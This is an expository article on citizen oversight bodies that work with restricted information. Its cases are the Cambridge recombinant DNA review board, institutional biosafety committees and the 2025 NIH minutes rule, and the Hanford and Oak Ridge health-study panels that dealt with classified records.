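# Lay Oversight Bodies That Work With Restricted Information in Nuclear and Dual-Use Programs

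## What lay oversight bodies are and how official secrecy limits them

A lay oversight body is a group of citizens who review a program they do not run, usually a government program, and report what they find. Almost none of these bodies can issue binding orders. Some sit for a few months and others for decades. Members serve as neighbors of a plant, as people who have worked in it, or as members of the public picked by an agency, rather than for their credentials. A retired chemist can still be a lay member if she serves as a neighbor.

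Since the 1970s, governments, especially in the United States, have appointed lay members to bodies that deal with nuclear weapons sites, past radiation releases and hazardous biology. Officials in all these fields keep secrets, sometimes for good reasons, such as protecting weapon designs from theft, and sometimes to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders find it hard to tell which. Citizens cannot check records they are not allowed to see, and those who are given access usually may not tell their neighbors what the records contain.

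### Experts, regulators and public hearings

An expert committee also gives non-binding advice, but its members are chosen for their expertise. One example is the US biosecurity board. Under the charter on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, voting members serve as subject matter experts, and "Public Perspective" comes last in an optional list of 21 fields. US law makes a roughly similar distinction between committee members who speak for a recognizable group and those whom an agency hires as temporary government employees for their expertise and checks for conflicts of interest. In 2004, GAO, the audit office of Congress, criticized agencies for appointing people to "represent" a field of expertise, which let experts skip the conflict check.

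A lay oversight body can write a letter objecting to a cleanup plan, but it cannot refuse a license or impose a fine. Regulators have those powers, and courts will back their decisions.

A lay oversight body meets repeatedly, so its members can ask follow-up questions and issue joint conclusions. Public hearings are open to any citizen, but people speak individually and don't continue meeting as a group. eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the federal regulations on advisory committees, makes a similar distinction. It excludes town halls and listening sessions where officials seek individual views and there are no regular meetings or collective recommendations.

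### The kinds of restricted information

The oldest relevant category of secret information is Restricted Data, which Congress defined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is what lawyers call "born classified": it is secret from the start and stays so until an official removes it from the category. Under the U.S. Code's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the official must decide whether publication would pose undue risk to the common defense and security, and the government must keep the category under continuous review. The broad definition matters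 a great deal to people who live near a plant, because it can cover how much plutonium the plant made in 1955, and an estimate of that year's stack emissions may depend on that figure.

Officials can also move data that mainly concern the military use of weapons out of the Restricted Data category if the atomic energy authorities and the Department of Defense agree that they can protect the data as defense information. The data are then usually called Formerly Restricted Data, which is misleading because they are still classified.

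Other classified information is governed by executive orders. An official who judges that disclosure would damage national security marks the material Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how severe the damage would be. Agencies must also protect controlled unclassified information, such as security plans or export-controlled engineering data. President Obama brought many older labels under this category in a 2010 order. The order also provided that the label alone does not settle whether a law requires disclosure, so lay members can question an official who cites only the label as grounds for withholding information.

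Trade secrets belong to companies, and contractors run much of the US weapons complex. To read a contractor's process description, a citizen needs the company's consent or a law that overrides it, even if she has a security clearance. Unpublished drafts, which agencies withhold because they are unfinished, are a lesser obstacle. The main problem for a lay body is timing, since the final version may appear only after the decision it supports.

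Researchers and officials also hold back some findings because publication could help an attacker. The biosecurity board was asked to study the "information hazards" of published computer-based research that could contribute to the design of a pandemic pathogen. Such a finding may not be classified. If an author, funder or journal simply decides to withhold it, there may be no official procedure for letting a citizen read it or for releasing it later.

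### Clearance and need to know

A security clearance is an official finding that a person may be trusted with classified information. Investigators look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and past conduct, and the process can take months. The Department of Energy grants its own clearances, L and the higher-level Q, for Restricted Data.

A security clearance alone does not give a person access to classified information. The order on classified information that President Obama signed in 2009 set three conditions for access: a finding that the person is trustworthy, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular item for an authorized government purpose. The need to know is a problem for lay bodies because the person who decides whether a resident needs an accident file to review the accident normally works for the agency that had the accident.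 A cleared member can therefore attend the review and still not get the file.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in October 1972, and it took effect the following January, according to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* entry in the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) sourcebook. A House committee had found in 1970 that advisory groups were multiplying without any common policy. Senators feared that advisers whom nobody watched could push officials away from the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (Stuessy and Marchsteiner 2024). Unlike these insiders, lay bodies tend to have too little influence, but the same rules govern them.

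The Act applies when the President or an agency sets up or controls a group to obtain its collective advice and at least one member is not a federal employee. It does not reach committees of the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve or the National Academy of Sciences, nor groups that advise state or local officials. A citizens' panel that reports to a governor owes nothing to it. For a group inside the Act, the main requirements are these:

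- The agency must file a charter before the group meets. It states the group's purpose, its cost, the number of members and the official to whom it reports. A committee lapses after two years unless the agency renews it or a statute provides otherwise.
- Membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). Nothing reserves a seat for a layperson.
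- A federal employee, the Designated Federal Officer, calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda (except for committees that advise the President), attends throughout and may adjourn. The committee cannot meet without that officer.
- Meetings are open. The agency publishes advance notice, keeps detailed minutes and lets anyone file a written statement.

Each of these rules is reasonable, but together they give the agency under review a good deal of control over its reviewers. Members serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, unless a statute or the President provides otherwise. To renew a committee it created at its own discretion, an agency must certify in writing that the committee is essential to agency business. Presidents ordered agencies to abolish a third of their discretionary committees in 1993 and again in 2019. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, statutes required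 only 58 percent of the 1,021 committees in fiscal 2023. The required notice for meetings has also shrunk, from the 15 days the Department of Energy told its cleanup boards to allow in 1996 to seven days under the current regulations, which date from December 2025.

To close a meeting, the federal officer must ask the head of the agency and cite a legal ground, and the head must give reasons in writing. The agency still keeps minutes of the closed session, and the committee must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. Since 1976 the grounds have come from the Government in the Sunshine Act, another open-meetings law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version, in the eCFR, includes properly classified matters, matters that a statute requires the government to withhold, and trade secrets. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies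 Desk Reference* (2022), a handbook for the cleanup boards, gives security as its example of a reason to close a meeting. Neither a controlled-but-unclassified label nor a paper's draft status is a ground by itself. The grounds do not mention findings that are merely dangerous to publish.

Closing a meeting keeps the public out but does not give board members security clearances. An uncleared board in closed session can therefore hear a trade secret if the company agrees, but it cannot hear a weapons secret.

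Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022), the public may inspect whatever an agency makes available to a committee, including drafts and working papers, unless a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. This strong public right also gives officials who worry about disclosure a reason to share less with the committee. Some private briefings are still possible, because members may gather facts together outside the open-meeting rules as long as they do not deliberate, and subcommittees that report only to their parent committee mostly fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

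### Four access routes

A lay body can learn about restricted matters through cleared members, an independent technical reviewer, declassification, or public documents. Many bodies combine these methods, and each has drawbacks.

Giving some members security clearances provides an oversight body with the fullest view of restricted information, but those members cannot disclose what they learn. For example, a retired pipefitter might read a secret accident report and conclude that the plant manager misled the town, yet be able to tell her neighbors only that she is worried. Uncleared members of the same board could not weigh her reasons, and if she were wrong, nobody outside could correct her.

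An independent technical reviewer is a specialist who reads the material on the body's behalf and reports back. Suppose a county panel hires a hydrologist to study restricted well data, and she reports that the contamination is "within the expected range", but no member can check the range. The panel then depends on her competence and on whoever pays her and gives her access to the data. Under EPA's *Site-Specific Advisory Board Final Guidance* (1996), issued jointly with the Department of Energy, a cleanup board could ask the department to fund such a review, but the consultant had to coordinate with the department to avoid delaying the cleanup. Hiring a reviewer still seems to me the most practical route for people who have jobs and cannot spend a year learning hydrology.

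Declassification is the only route that gives the public the same document as the board, and the document stays public after the board dissolves. It is slow because reviewers have to read old paper records page by page, and where Restricted Data is involved they start by presuming that each page is secret. A panel might ask for a 1957 release log in March and receive it nineteen months later, with two columns blacked out, after the department has signed the cleanup plan.

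Members who work only from public documents can say everything they know, but they don't know what has been kept secret. For example, a town committee might read every published monitoring report, find nothing alarming, and never learn that the plant had a second stack with secret readings. The committee could not estimate how much it didn't know, because nothing in the published reports would show that anything was missing.

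### What counts as influence

Two questions apply to every body: what could its members see, and what did they change? A charter, clearance list or contract usually records what members could see. Their influence is harder to establish because boards under the Act can only advise. An official always makes the final decision, and may have already planned to do what the board asked.

An oversight body has evidence of influence when an agency reverses or alters a decision, releases a document it had been withholding, or tightens a standard after the body pressed for that change. The evidence is strong when the agency's earlier position is on record and its reply credits the recommendation, and weaker when only the sequence of events is known. Counts of "accepted" recommendations prove little, because a board that recommends what the department already intends to do will score very well. Looking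 for changes in agency decisions also misses some influence, such as when managers quietly drop a plan to avoid defending it before the board, and I don't know a good way to count such cases.

Official thanks are not evidence that a board had influence, since the 1996 guidance directed headquarters to "formally recognize and thank" board members. More usefully, the same document required the department to tell the boards which parts of their advice it rejected, and why. Congress imposed a similar duty only for committees that advise the President, and it must receive a written response to their public reports within a year. For other committees, the written record depends on the agency's own rules and habits. An agency that wants to renew a discretionary committee must also summarize the committee's accomplishments, but these summaries need careful reading because they are written to justify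 renewal.

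## Citizens in the review of genetic engineering, from 1976

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, Janet Mertz and other researchers at Stanford University worked out how to insert pieces of foreign DNA into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Biologists call the combined DNA recombinant DNA. In 1974 a panel under Berg warned in *Science* that some of these molecules could be hazardous, and many biologists agreed to postpone the riskier experiments. They worried, for example, that a bacterium engineered to resist antibiotics might escape from a laboratory.

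The following year scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to discuss how the work could resume. Some people had asked for laboratory technicians, custodians and other members of the public to be included. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), the participants were mostly senior scientists, with a few lawyers and officials. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that drew largely on the meeting. They sorted laboratories into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and called for weakened host bacteria in some experiments. The guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, and NIH could punish violations only by withholding that money.

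### The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the plan in the classified section of a local paper. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, notes that the advertisement mentioned tumors, viruses and plasmids but not recombinant DNA. Few people came. Several Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory on safety grounds, however, and scientists who shared their worries invited a city councillor to an internal review. In June a cover story in a Boston weekly brought the dispute to the attention of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years.

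The council held two crowded hearings, on June 23 and July 7. At the second, members voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, a 1976 account by Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue. Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant work. The council later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. It also voted to set up a review board.

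City manager James Sullivan (1976) explained his choice of members in a letter to the council that August. Some people had wanted a board of supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens between them. He thought the two sides would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. Others had wanted biologists and geneticists, but the scientists were themselves divided, and he doubted he could find any who had not already made up their minds. So he picked nine residents "from different walks of life":

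- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a former mayor who ran a business, as vice-chair
- a former city councillor
- a structural engineer
- a physician specializing in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a member of a neighborhood citizens' committee
- Sheldon Krimsky, who helped run a policy program at Tufts University

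None of the board's members was a molecular biologist, though two were doctors and one was a nurse. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People, so the board was not quite as neutral as Sullivan's letter suggested.

Sullivan asked the board whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He sent the members the NIH guidelines and a large amount of material from both sides. They could hire scientific consultants with his approval, request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, and ask for the plans of P3 laboratories. Sullivan's letter did not let them compel answers, but the universities had a strong reason to cooperate while the moratorium lasted.

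The members met for five months and cross-examined experts for and against the research, according to the history *A Controversy On Tape*. Scheffler describes the result as a citizens' court, in which the research had to be shown safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Cross-examination was a good way for outsiders to learn the subject. A member who didn't follow an argument about bacterial survival could put it to a biologist who disputed it and hear where the two experts disagreed.

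The board sent its report to the health commissioner on December 21, 1976, recommending that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra restrictions. The members considered the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside their charge and declined to take them up, but they said that scientists should not settle questions of risk and benefit among themselves. They also claimed an advantage over expert reviewers, who might sympathize with colleagues about to lose grants or staff. They called this sympathy the "empathy factor" and said it had played no part in their deliberations.

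### What Cambridge enacted

The council adopted the board's conditions by 9 votes to 0 on February 7, 1977. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), all such experiments had to follow the NIH guidelines, and institutions had to do several further things:

- write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff
- use, for every P3 experiment, a weakened host strain that NIH had certified at its EK2 grade or higher
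- check that strains were pure and test the resulting organisms for resistance to common antibiotics
- try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in laboratory workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city
- put technicians and at least one community representative with no tie to the institution on their own biohazards committees

The ordinance banned anything riskier than P3 work with an EK2 strain. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facilities.

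There is strong evidence that the Cambridge board influenced the city's policy. The ordinance named the board's report as the source of its conditions, and it stopped experiments that federal rules allowed. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that work he wanted to do was "legal by NIH" but illegal in Cambridge. The board also moved the council toward allowing research. The council had voted narrowly to halt the work, but now voted unanimously to let most of it proceed. The Harvard Crimson reported that both Matthew Meselson, who favored the research, and George Wald, who opposed it, praised the board. Wald's praise counts for more because the board had decided against him.

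The oversight system the board left behind was less durable. In the spring of 1979, the chair of the Cambridge Biohazards Committee reported that the committee had lost so many members that it could no longer enforce anything. When the biotechnology company Biogen asked about opening a laboratory in 1980, it emerged that the council had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules in a 1978 ordinance, apparently without anyone noticing.

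Biogen wanted Cambridge to restore its rules because the company's managers preferred a city that had already debated genetic engineering to a neighboring one that might begin the debate after they had built. The city reconvened the review board, whose members found that wooden sewer pipes more than a century old served many homes and businesses near the site and often leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before discharging it, and persuaded the city to replace a full annual permit review with an annual inspection. The revised ordinance passed 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci dissenting. When Biogen applied to expand in 1982, no residents came to object.

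### Public members on the national committee

NIH's own advisory body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, was set up in October 1974 in response to public concern, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, but at first only scientists sat on it. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, ordered NIH to add people from outside science. The enlarged committee had 25 members, about a third of them nonscientists. Berg and several other scientists protested that laymen would not understand the issues, according to the National Library of Medicine. One of the newcomers, the former congressman Ray Thornton, later chaired the committee.

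Public members read university proposals on the same terms as the scientists, and most of this material was open. Congress considered bills to extend the guidelines to private industry but never passed one, so companies did not have to submit their plans, though many did. Members do not need a security clearance to hear trade secrets in a closed meeting, so the committee could discuss a confidential manufacturing process with its lay members present.

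The weak point was that a company could choose not to take part. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a safety committee with NIH.

From the 1980s much of the committee's attention went to human gene therapy, and its open meetings let the public hear experts discuss particular trials. NIH gradually moved trials out of those meetings. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1996), NIH allowed written review of treatments for single patients between the quarterly meetings in 1993, and in 1994 it let a few members review categories of trials in writing if the committee had found that they posed no significant risk. In 1997 NIH ended the committee's power to approve trials. It later asked the National Academies whether the committee should go on reviewing individual trials,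 and a panel of 11 experts studied the question for eight months. In 2019 NIH ended those reviews, on the grounds that the Food and Drug Administration already did the job, and turned the committee into a general advisory body on new biotechnologies.

This decline happened because the risks looked smaller after two decades and another regulator had the legal power. Lay members did not cause it, and secrecy had little to do with it. It is hard to say what the lay members changed. They could question a trial in public, which may have made the sponsors more careful, but the scientists could outvote them two to one.

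### The outside members of biosafety committees

The third arrangement applies much more widely. Any institution that receives NIH funding for recombinant DNA research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which approves experiments before they start. The guidelines require at least two members with no affiliation to the institution. The committee must keep minutes and supply them to anyone who asks, and NIH encourages open meetings where privacy and commercial interests permit.

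Most institutions formally met the requirement for two unaffiliated members. In 1987 GAO sent questionnaires to the chairs of all 312 registered committees and received 261 replies, which showed that 93 percent of public-sector committees and 98 percent of private ones had two such members. But these members, who could work at another university in the same city, came mostly from genetic engineering, the background that chairs considered least useful in an outside member. Chairs most wanted people from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had one in an outside seat.

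The chairs were fairly happy with their outside members. About 70 percent said these members voiced community concerns, improved the review process and helped other members judge colleagues' work impartially, and 76 percent would have kept them even without the rule. Ninety-two percent disagreed that outsiders threatened the security of proprietary information. The chairs were judging their own committees, so their answers are likely to be generous, but they would have been quick to complain if outside members had been leaking trade secrets.

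Very few committees involved the wider public. Only 9 percent of public-sector committees encouraged open meetings, and no private ones did.

Committees also depended on researchers to come forward. About a third of public-sector chairs thought it at least somewhat likely that research subject to the rules was going on without their knowledge. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a professor at Montana State University, released a genetically engineered bacterium into 14 elm trees and applied to his committee only in July. The university had not formally set up its committee until the previous December. Strobel received a reprimand, and the committee's chairman thought that far too mild. (The committee later concluded that the strain probably contained no recombinant DNA, so that federal pesticide rules applied instead of the NIH guidelines.)

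### Hammond's requests for minutes

In 2004, Edward Hammond, who ran a small bioweapons watchdog called the Sunshine Project, asked 390 committees for their minutes. He was looking for information about weapons research, but many institutions refused to share minutes, and others had trouble showing that their committees existed. He told Undark that the committee at Utah State University "had not met in like 10 years, or maybe ever".

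His group assessed 439 committees and judged that fewer than 5 percent provided "adequate" public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The grade measured how committees answered requests for records, by a standard the campaign group set, so a committee could have failed and still reviewed experiments well. Defenders of the committees replied that universities had misunderstood loosely written guidelines, according to a press article reposted by GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering. NIH sent committees two memoranda in 2004 to clarify the guidelines. One of them, *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* (Patterson, 2004), covered how to prepare minutes and who could have them.

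Hammond's complaint fits with other evidence. Researchers surveyed hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010 and found that many did not train their members and that many approved research without the full committee. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions admitted having no formal process for making sure that relevant experiments reached the committee. NIH sometimes intervened. After it found in 2007 that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly, it made the members review all the relevant research on campus again. But an NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit committees, because it saw itself as a funder.

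Undark ran its own test in October 2021, asking eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. After six weeks, none had sent minutes. Four eventually granted both requests, and a fifth had minutes ready after almost five months. NYU Langone, one of the four, required the reporter to travel to a conference room to watch an entirely virtual meeting, with a press officer and someone from the legal office present.

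At the three meetings Undark did attend, members discussed the research seriously. A community member at Columbia with expertise in clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both the SARS and MERS viruses had adequate procedures for keeping them apart. Undark found that community members were often scientists or biosafety professionals. David Gillum, a former president of the main US association of biosafety specialists, said that companies had invited him to fill community seats.

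Since about 2016, firms have also run entire committees for a fee. By 2022, three companies together ran more than 1,000. One charged around $6,000 a year and paid members about $150 a meeting. Another kept a network of community members in every major US city who could join a committee at short notice. These committees can satisfy the rule, but a member called in by a contractor for a six-day review has little time to find out what the neighbors think.

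Institutions may redact minutes before releasing them. Biosafety officers want to protect intellectual property, the location of some laboratories, and researchers who have received threats. These are reasonable grounds for blacking out a line or a name, but they don't explain why a university would take five months to produce the document.

### The 2025 rule on rosters and minutes

NIH announced on March 28, 2025 that from June 1 it would publish the rosters of all registered committees, with each member's name and role. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH also told institutions to post the approved minutes of every meeting held from that date on a public website. Minutes of earlier meetings remain available only on request. According to UCLA's guidance to its researchers, institutions may still redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not the name of the lead investigator.

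Since the 2025 requirement, a resident can look up who holds a committee's community seats and whether the committee meets. Previously, outsiders had to request the minutes. U.S. Right to Know, which campaigns for research transparency, built its collection of committee minutes through freedom-of-information requests. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page now lists ten meetings from June 2025 to March 2026, about one a month, and still cites the 2025 requirement. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025) record that six members attended the July 15 meeting and seven did not.

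Two universities that posted their minutes do not represent the thousands of committees in the system, and the institutions that ignored Hammond deserve closer attention. The notice sets no penalty for failing to post and no procedure for checking. The rosters give each member's role on the committee but not her profession, so a reader still has to search each name to find out whether the community representative is a retired virologist. NIH did not change the rule requiring two outside members.

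Local governments have gone further than NIH. In Boston, an independent committee convened by the city's health commission must approve all research in laboratories at the two highest containment levels. Boston University, which studies Ebola in one such laboratory, was voluntarily posting its biosafety minutes years before the federal rule. A university official told Undark that the local rules slow research down and do not necessarily make anyone safer. The commission replied that its inspections give residents an assurance that federal oversight cannot.

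### Lay judgment when little is secret

People who favor citizen review often cite Cambridge, with good reason. Nine residents without training in molecular biology took five months to learn a disputed technical subject, reached a conclusion that scientists on both sides respected, and wrote conditions precise enough to enact. Berg's fear that laymen would not understand the science looks wrong here, at least for members who have months to study it and experts to question.

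Almost nothing the citizens on the review board needed was secret. NIH had published its guidelines, biologists were arguing in public, and the universities could legally hand over laboratory plans. The disagreement among experts mattered most. A Harvard biologist who thought the new laboratory unsafe could tell a councillor and a newspaper, and the board could then question him alongside his opponents. An engineer at a plutonium plant who told a councillor about its production records could have gone to prison. Without dissenters who are free to speak, a lay board has to take the program's own experts at their word, and cross-examination loses most of its value.

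Trade secrets provide the closest test in this field of how lay members handle restricted information, and the chairs reported that the outside members handled them well. This was a mild test, because a leaked trade secret mainly costs the company money. Most of the outside members were also professionals who knew what to look for, so the survey provides little evidence of how a pipefitter or a shopkeeper would have done.

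The Cambridge board's discovery of the sewer pipes depended less on openness than the rest of its record. Board members found the pipes by asking where the waste would go after it left the building, which the NIH guidelines did not address. Residents near a secret plant could ask the same question and could probably trace the pipes, but they would need the plant's records to find out what had gone down them.

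## Health-study panels and secret records at nuclear weapons sites, 1986–1999

People living near the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State got their first large batch of plant records in 1986, about forty years after operators wrote the oldest of them. Karen Dorn Steele, a Spokane reporter, described the events leading up to the release in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. The Reagan administration restarted a Hanford plutonium factory in October 1983, and the next year a worker there risked her security clearance to warn Dorn Steele of a possible explosion. Farmers across the Columbia River then told Dorn Steele about lambs born mummified in the early 1960s and men in white suits who walked their fields with Geiger counters. One couple kept a "death map" of cancers and early heart attacks. Hanford's top radiological safety officer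 told her that the Department of Energy had done no studies outside the site and would not expect to find anything.

Dorn Steele's newspaper sought the Hanford records under the Freedom of Information Act. Newspapers in Seattle and Portland, the Hanford Education Action League (a Spokane citizens' group), and the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, D.C., also pressed for them. The Department of Energy released 19,000 pages early in 1986. (Dorn Steele dates the release to March, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* dates it to February.) Hanford had no lay body yet, so reporters and residents read the pages themselves.

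They found that Hanford's stacks had released nearly a million curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1957. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 released 15 to 24 curies of radioactive iodine. Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, a guide to papers from the later lawsuits, gives a lower Hanford total of about 740,000 curies and calls it a product of negotiation, scientific extrapolation and historical interpretation.

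The pages also mentioned a "Green Run". In December 1949 the Air Force had Hanford process fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90, according to WISE, an antinuclear news service. Operators turned off the filters that caught the iodine. The Air Force wanted to practice tracking the kind of cloud it expected from Soviet plutonium plants. Residents had to keep asking for the details. The department released most of the Green Run report in 1989, after the Spokane group filed a request, and the Air Force declassified further sections in 1991.

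### From plant logs to a cancer risk

The releases raised the question of how much iodine had reached people living nearby. Nobody had measured the dose to a child drinking milk in 1950, so scientists had to estimate it from the plant's operations, a method called dose reconstruction. One example is the reconstruction for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where from 1944 to 1956 chemists dissolved used reactor fuel to extract radioactive lanthanum for research on implosion bombs. The fuel still contained iodine-131, a short-lived radioactive form of iodine, and some of it escaped into the air. The steps and figures below come from the Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel's *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health* (1999), except where another source is named.

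1. Researchers first find the records. Those at Oak Ridge filled tens of thousands of cubic feet in 44 repositories, and included published reports and handwritten logbooks. Some key facts appeared only in classified documents, and a person without a clearance could not look through those to see what to ask for.
2. They then estimate the releases. The chemists dissolved about 30,000 slugs of fuel in 730 batches, which released an estimated 9,000 to 40,000 curies of iodine-131. At a plutonium plant, figures like these would show how much bomb material the plant made, so officials had a reason to guard them.
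3. Next they model how wind and water carried the material. Where air measurements exist, they can divide the concentration at one place by the release rate, which gives a dilution factor written χ/Q. Many of Hanford's environmental monitoring reports from the 1940s to the 1960s were still classified in the 1980s, according to The Spokesman-Review.
4. They estimate what people took in. For iodine the main source was milk, especially from a family cow or goat. Half of any iodine-131 decays in eight days, so the share left after *t* days is 2<sup>−*t*/8</sup>, and milk that took three days to reach the table had lost about a quarter. Residents could describe their own diets without a clearance. But a researcher has to know which substance escaped before she can ask about the right food, and officials kept the names of several materials secret.
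5. Finally they turn the intake into a dose and the dose into a risk. The Oak Ridge scientists assumed that extra thyroid cancers rose in proportion to both the dose and the normal rate of the disease. For chemicals that do not cause cancer, they divided the daily intake by a level that the Environmental Protection Agency considers safe. This calculation also needs the name of the substance.

Almost every input was uncertain, so the researchers repeated each calculation hundreds of times with random combinations of plausible values and reported a range that they were 95 percent confident contained the true answer. For a girl born in 1952 who drank ordinary commercial milk from the region, the added lifetime risk of thyroid cancer was between 3 in 100,000 and 5 in 1,000, with a central value of 4 in 10,000. That central value is a tenth of the average Tennessee woman's risk, which is about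 40 in 10,000. The top of the range is more than 150 times the bottom, and the panel said plainly that the results could not explain why a particular woman fell ill.

### The Oak Ridge panel

Tennessee and the Department of Energy signed an oversight agreement in 1991, and the state's health commissioner appointed a 12-member steering panel, which began work early in 1992. The department gave the state about $14 million for the health studies, but the state chose and managed the contractors. A 16-month feasibility study came first, and the full reconstruction ran from 1994 to 1999. The panel held 48 numbered meetings, all open to the public. It advised a state agency, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not govern it.

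The panel was only partly a lay body. By the end it had 11 members. Four served as technical experts, and three represented the state health department, the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Department of Energy. The other four held the seats for workers, the city and the public at large. One was Jacqueline Holloway, who had been a union health and safety representative at the Oak Ridge laboratory. The city's representative was an environmental engineer who worked for a company cleaning up one of the plants. The two at-large members were a regional director of the state health department and a retired nuclear physicist from the laboratory. The member with the weakest ties to the plants was probably Ralph Hutchison, a pastor who coordinated a local peace group, and he left a few months before the reconstruction finished.

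Hutchison and Holloway could see what the contractors were able to publish, which at first left out a lot. The Y-12 plant had used huge quantities of mercury in the 1950s and early 1960s to separate lithium for hydrogen bombs, and the department still kept key facts about this work classified. Contractors could not name several materials used to make weapon parts at Y-12. At the K-25 uranium enrichment plant, much of the basic process was classified, and the first-phase reports could not describe how workers had made the barriers that separated the uranium.

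The panel responded by forming a subcommittee of members who held active Q clearances. The panel's account does not name them, but people with active clearances usually work, or recently worked, in the weapons program. The subcommittee met periodically with cleared officials and contractors in classified sessions, then told the rest of the panel the "general nature" of what it had heard. It also asked the department to review particular items for declassification, which was probably the more useful part of its work.

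As the first phase ended, the panel debated whether to publish a classified supplement to its reports. Leaving out relevant facts was a serious quality problem, but several members argued that the public would not trust the panel if it withheld relevant information. Members were deeply divided, and they eventually decided that they did not need a formal supplement.

The Energy Department solved most of the panel's problem with secret records by declassifying information. Around the time the second phase began, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary ordered a nationwide declassification review. Within six months the department announced that Y-12 had assembled about 24 million pounds of mercury for the lithium work. In December 1997 her successor, Federico Peña, announced that the department would declassify all the secret names of materials at its sites. The panel reported that by the end, all the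 information its studies needed was public.

It is unclear how much credit the panel deserves for this. In its summary, the panel credits its own "sustained and successful efforts" to persuade the department, but its chapter on procedure describes a national campaign to improve the department's public credibility. Both may have contributed. The panel had asked for specific items that the department was withholding, and the department later released them, but O'Leary might have released them anyway.

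The contractors searched the records for more than 15,000 hours, with one analyst working on site full time, and formally documented 151 interviews with people who knew about past operations. They still could not read everything, and concentrated on the repositories that seemed most likely to matter. These are the main results:

- Iodine-131 probably caused between 6 and about 80 extra thyroid cancers among people within 24 miles of the laboratory, and between 25 and 150 within 124 miles. Girls under five who drank milk from a backyard cow or goat faced the greatest risk.
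- Y-12 lost about 350,000 pounds of mercury to air and water, some 60,000 pounds more than the department had estimated in the 1980s. Some children nearby may have inhaled enough to damage their nervous systems. Roughly a hundred or more fetuses, but probably well under a thousand, received doses above the highest level at which researchers had seen no harm, because their mothers ate contaminated fish.
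- PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, probably caused fewer than three cancers, and radioactive material in White Oak Creek fewer than one.

The panel concluded that the releases had probably harmed some people. Officials rarely say this about their own plants, and the conclusion carries some weight because the department had a seat on the panel and paid for its work. But the panel recommended against formal studies of disease in the exposed population because it thought current methods were unlikely to detect effects of this size.

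Contractors screened the formerly classified substances using the most cautious assumptions about losses, and none qualified for further study. They also found that official estimates of uranium releases were generally too low, and their screening put the cancer risk from uranium just under the panel's cutoff of 1 in 10,000. The closest residents lived less than half a mile from Y-12 in Scarboro, an African-American community that had no air monitor when releases were highest.

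The panel had to vote on how to fill this gap. A ridge separates Scarboro from the plant, and a model that assumed flat ground greatly overestimated the uranium in Scarboro's air. A majority approved using dilution factors based on measurements from 1986 to 1995. Some of those measurements gave much higher factors than others, so the calculation used all of them, which made the estimate four times as high as it would have been with only the lower set. The panel treated the result as provisional and asked the department to release a harmless tracer gas at Y-12 and measure how much reached Scarboro. It also wanted soil cores from the neighborhoods closest to the plants.

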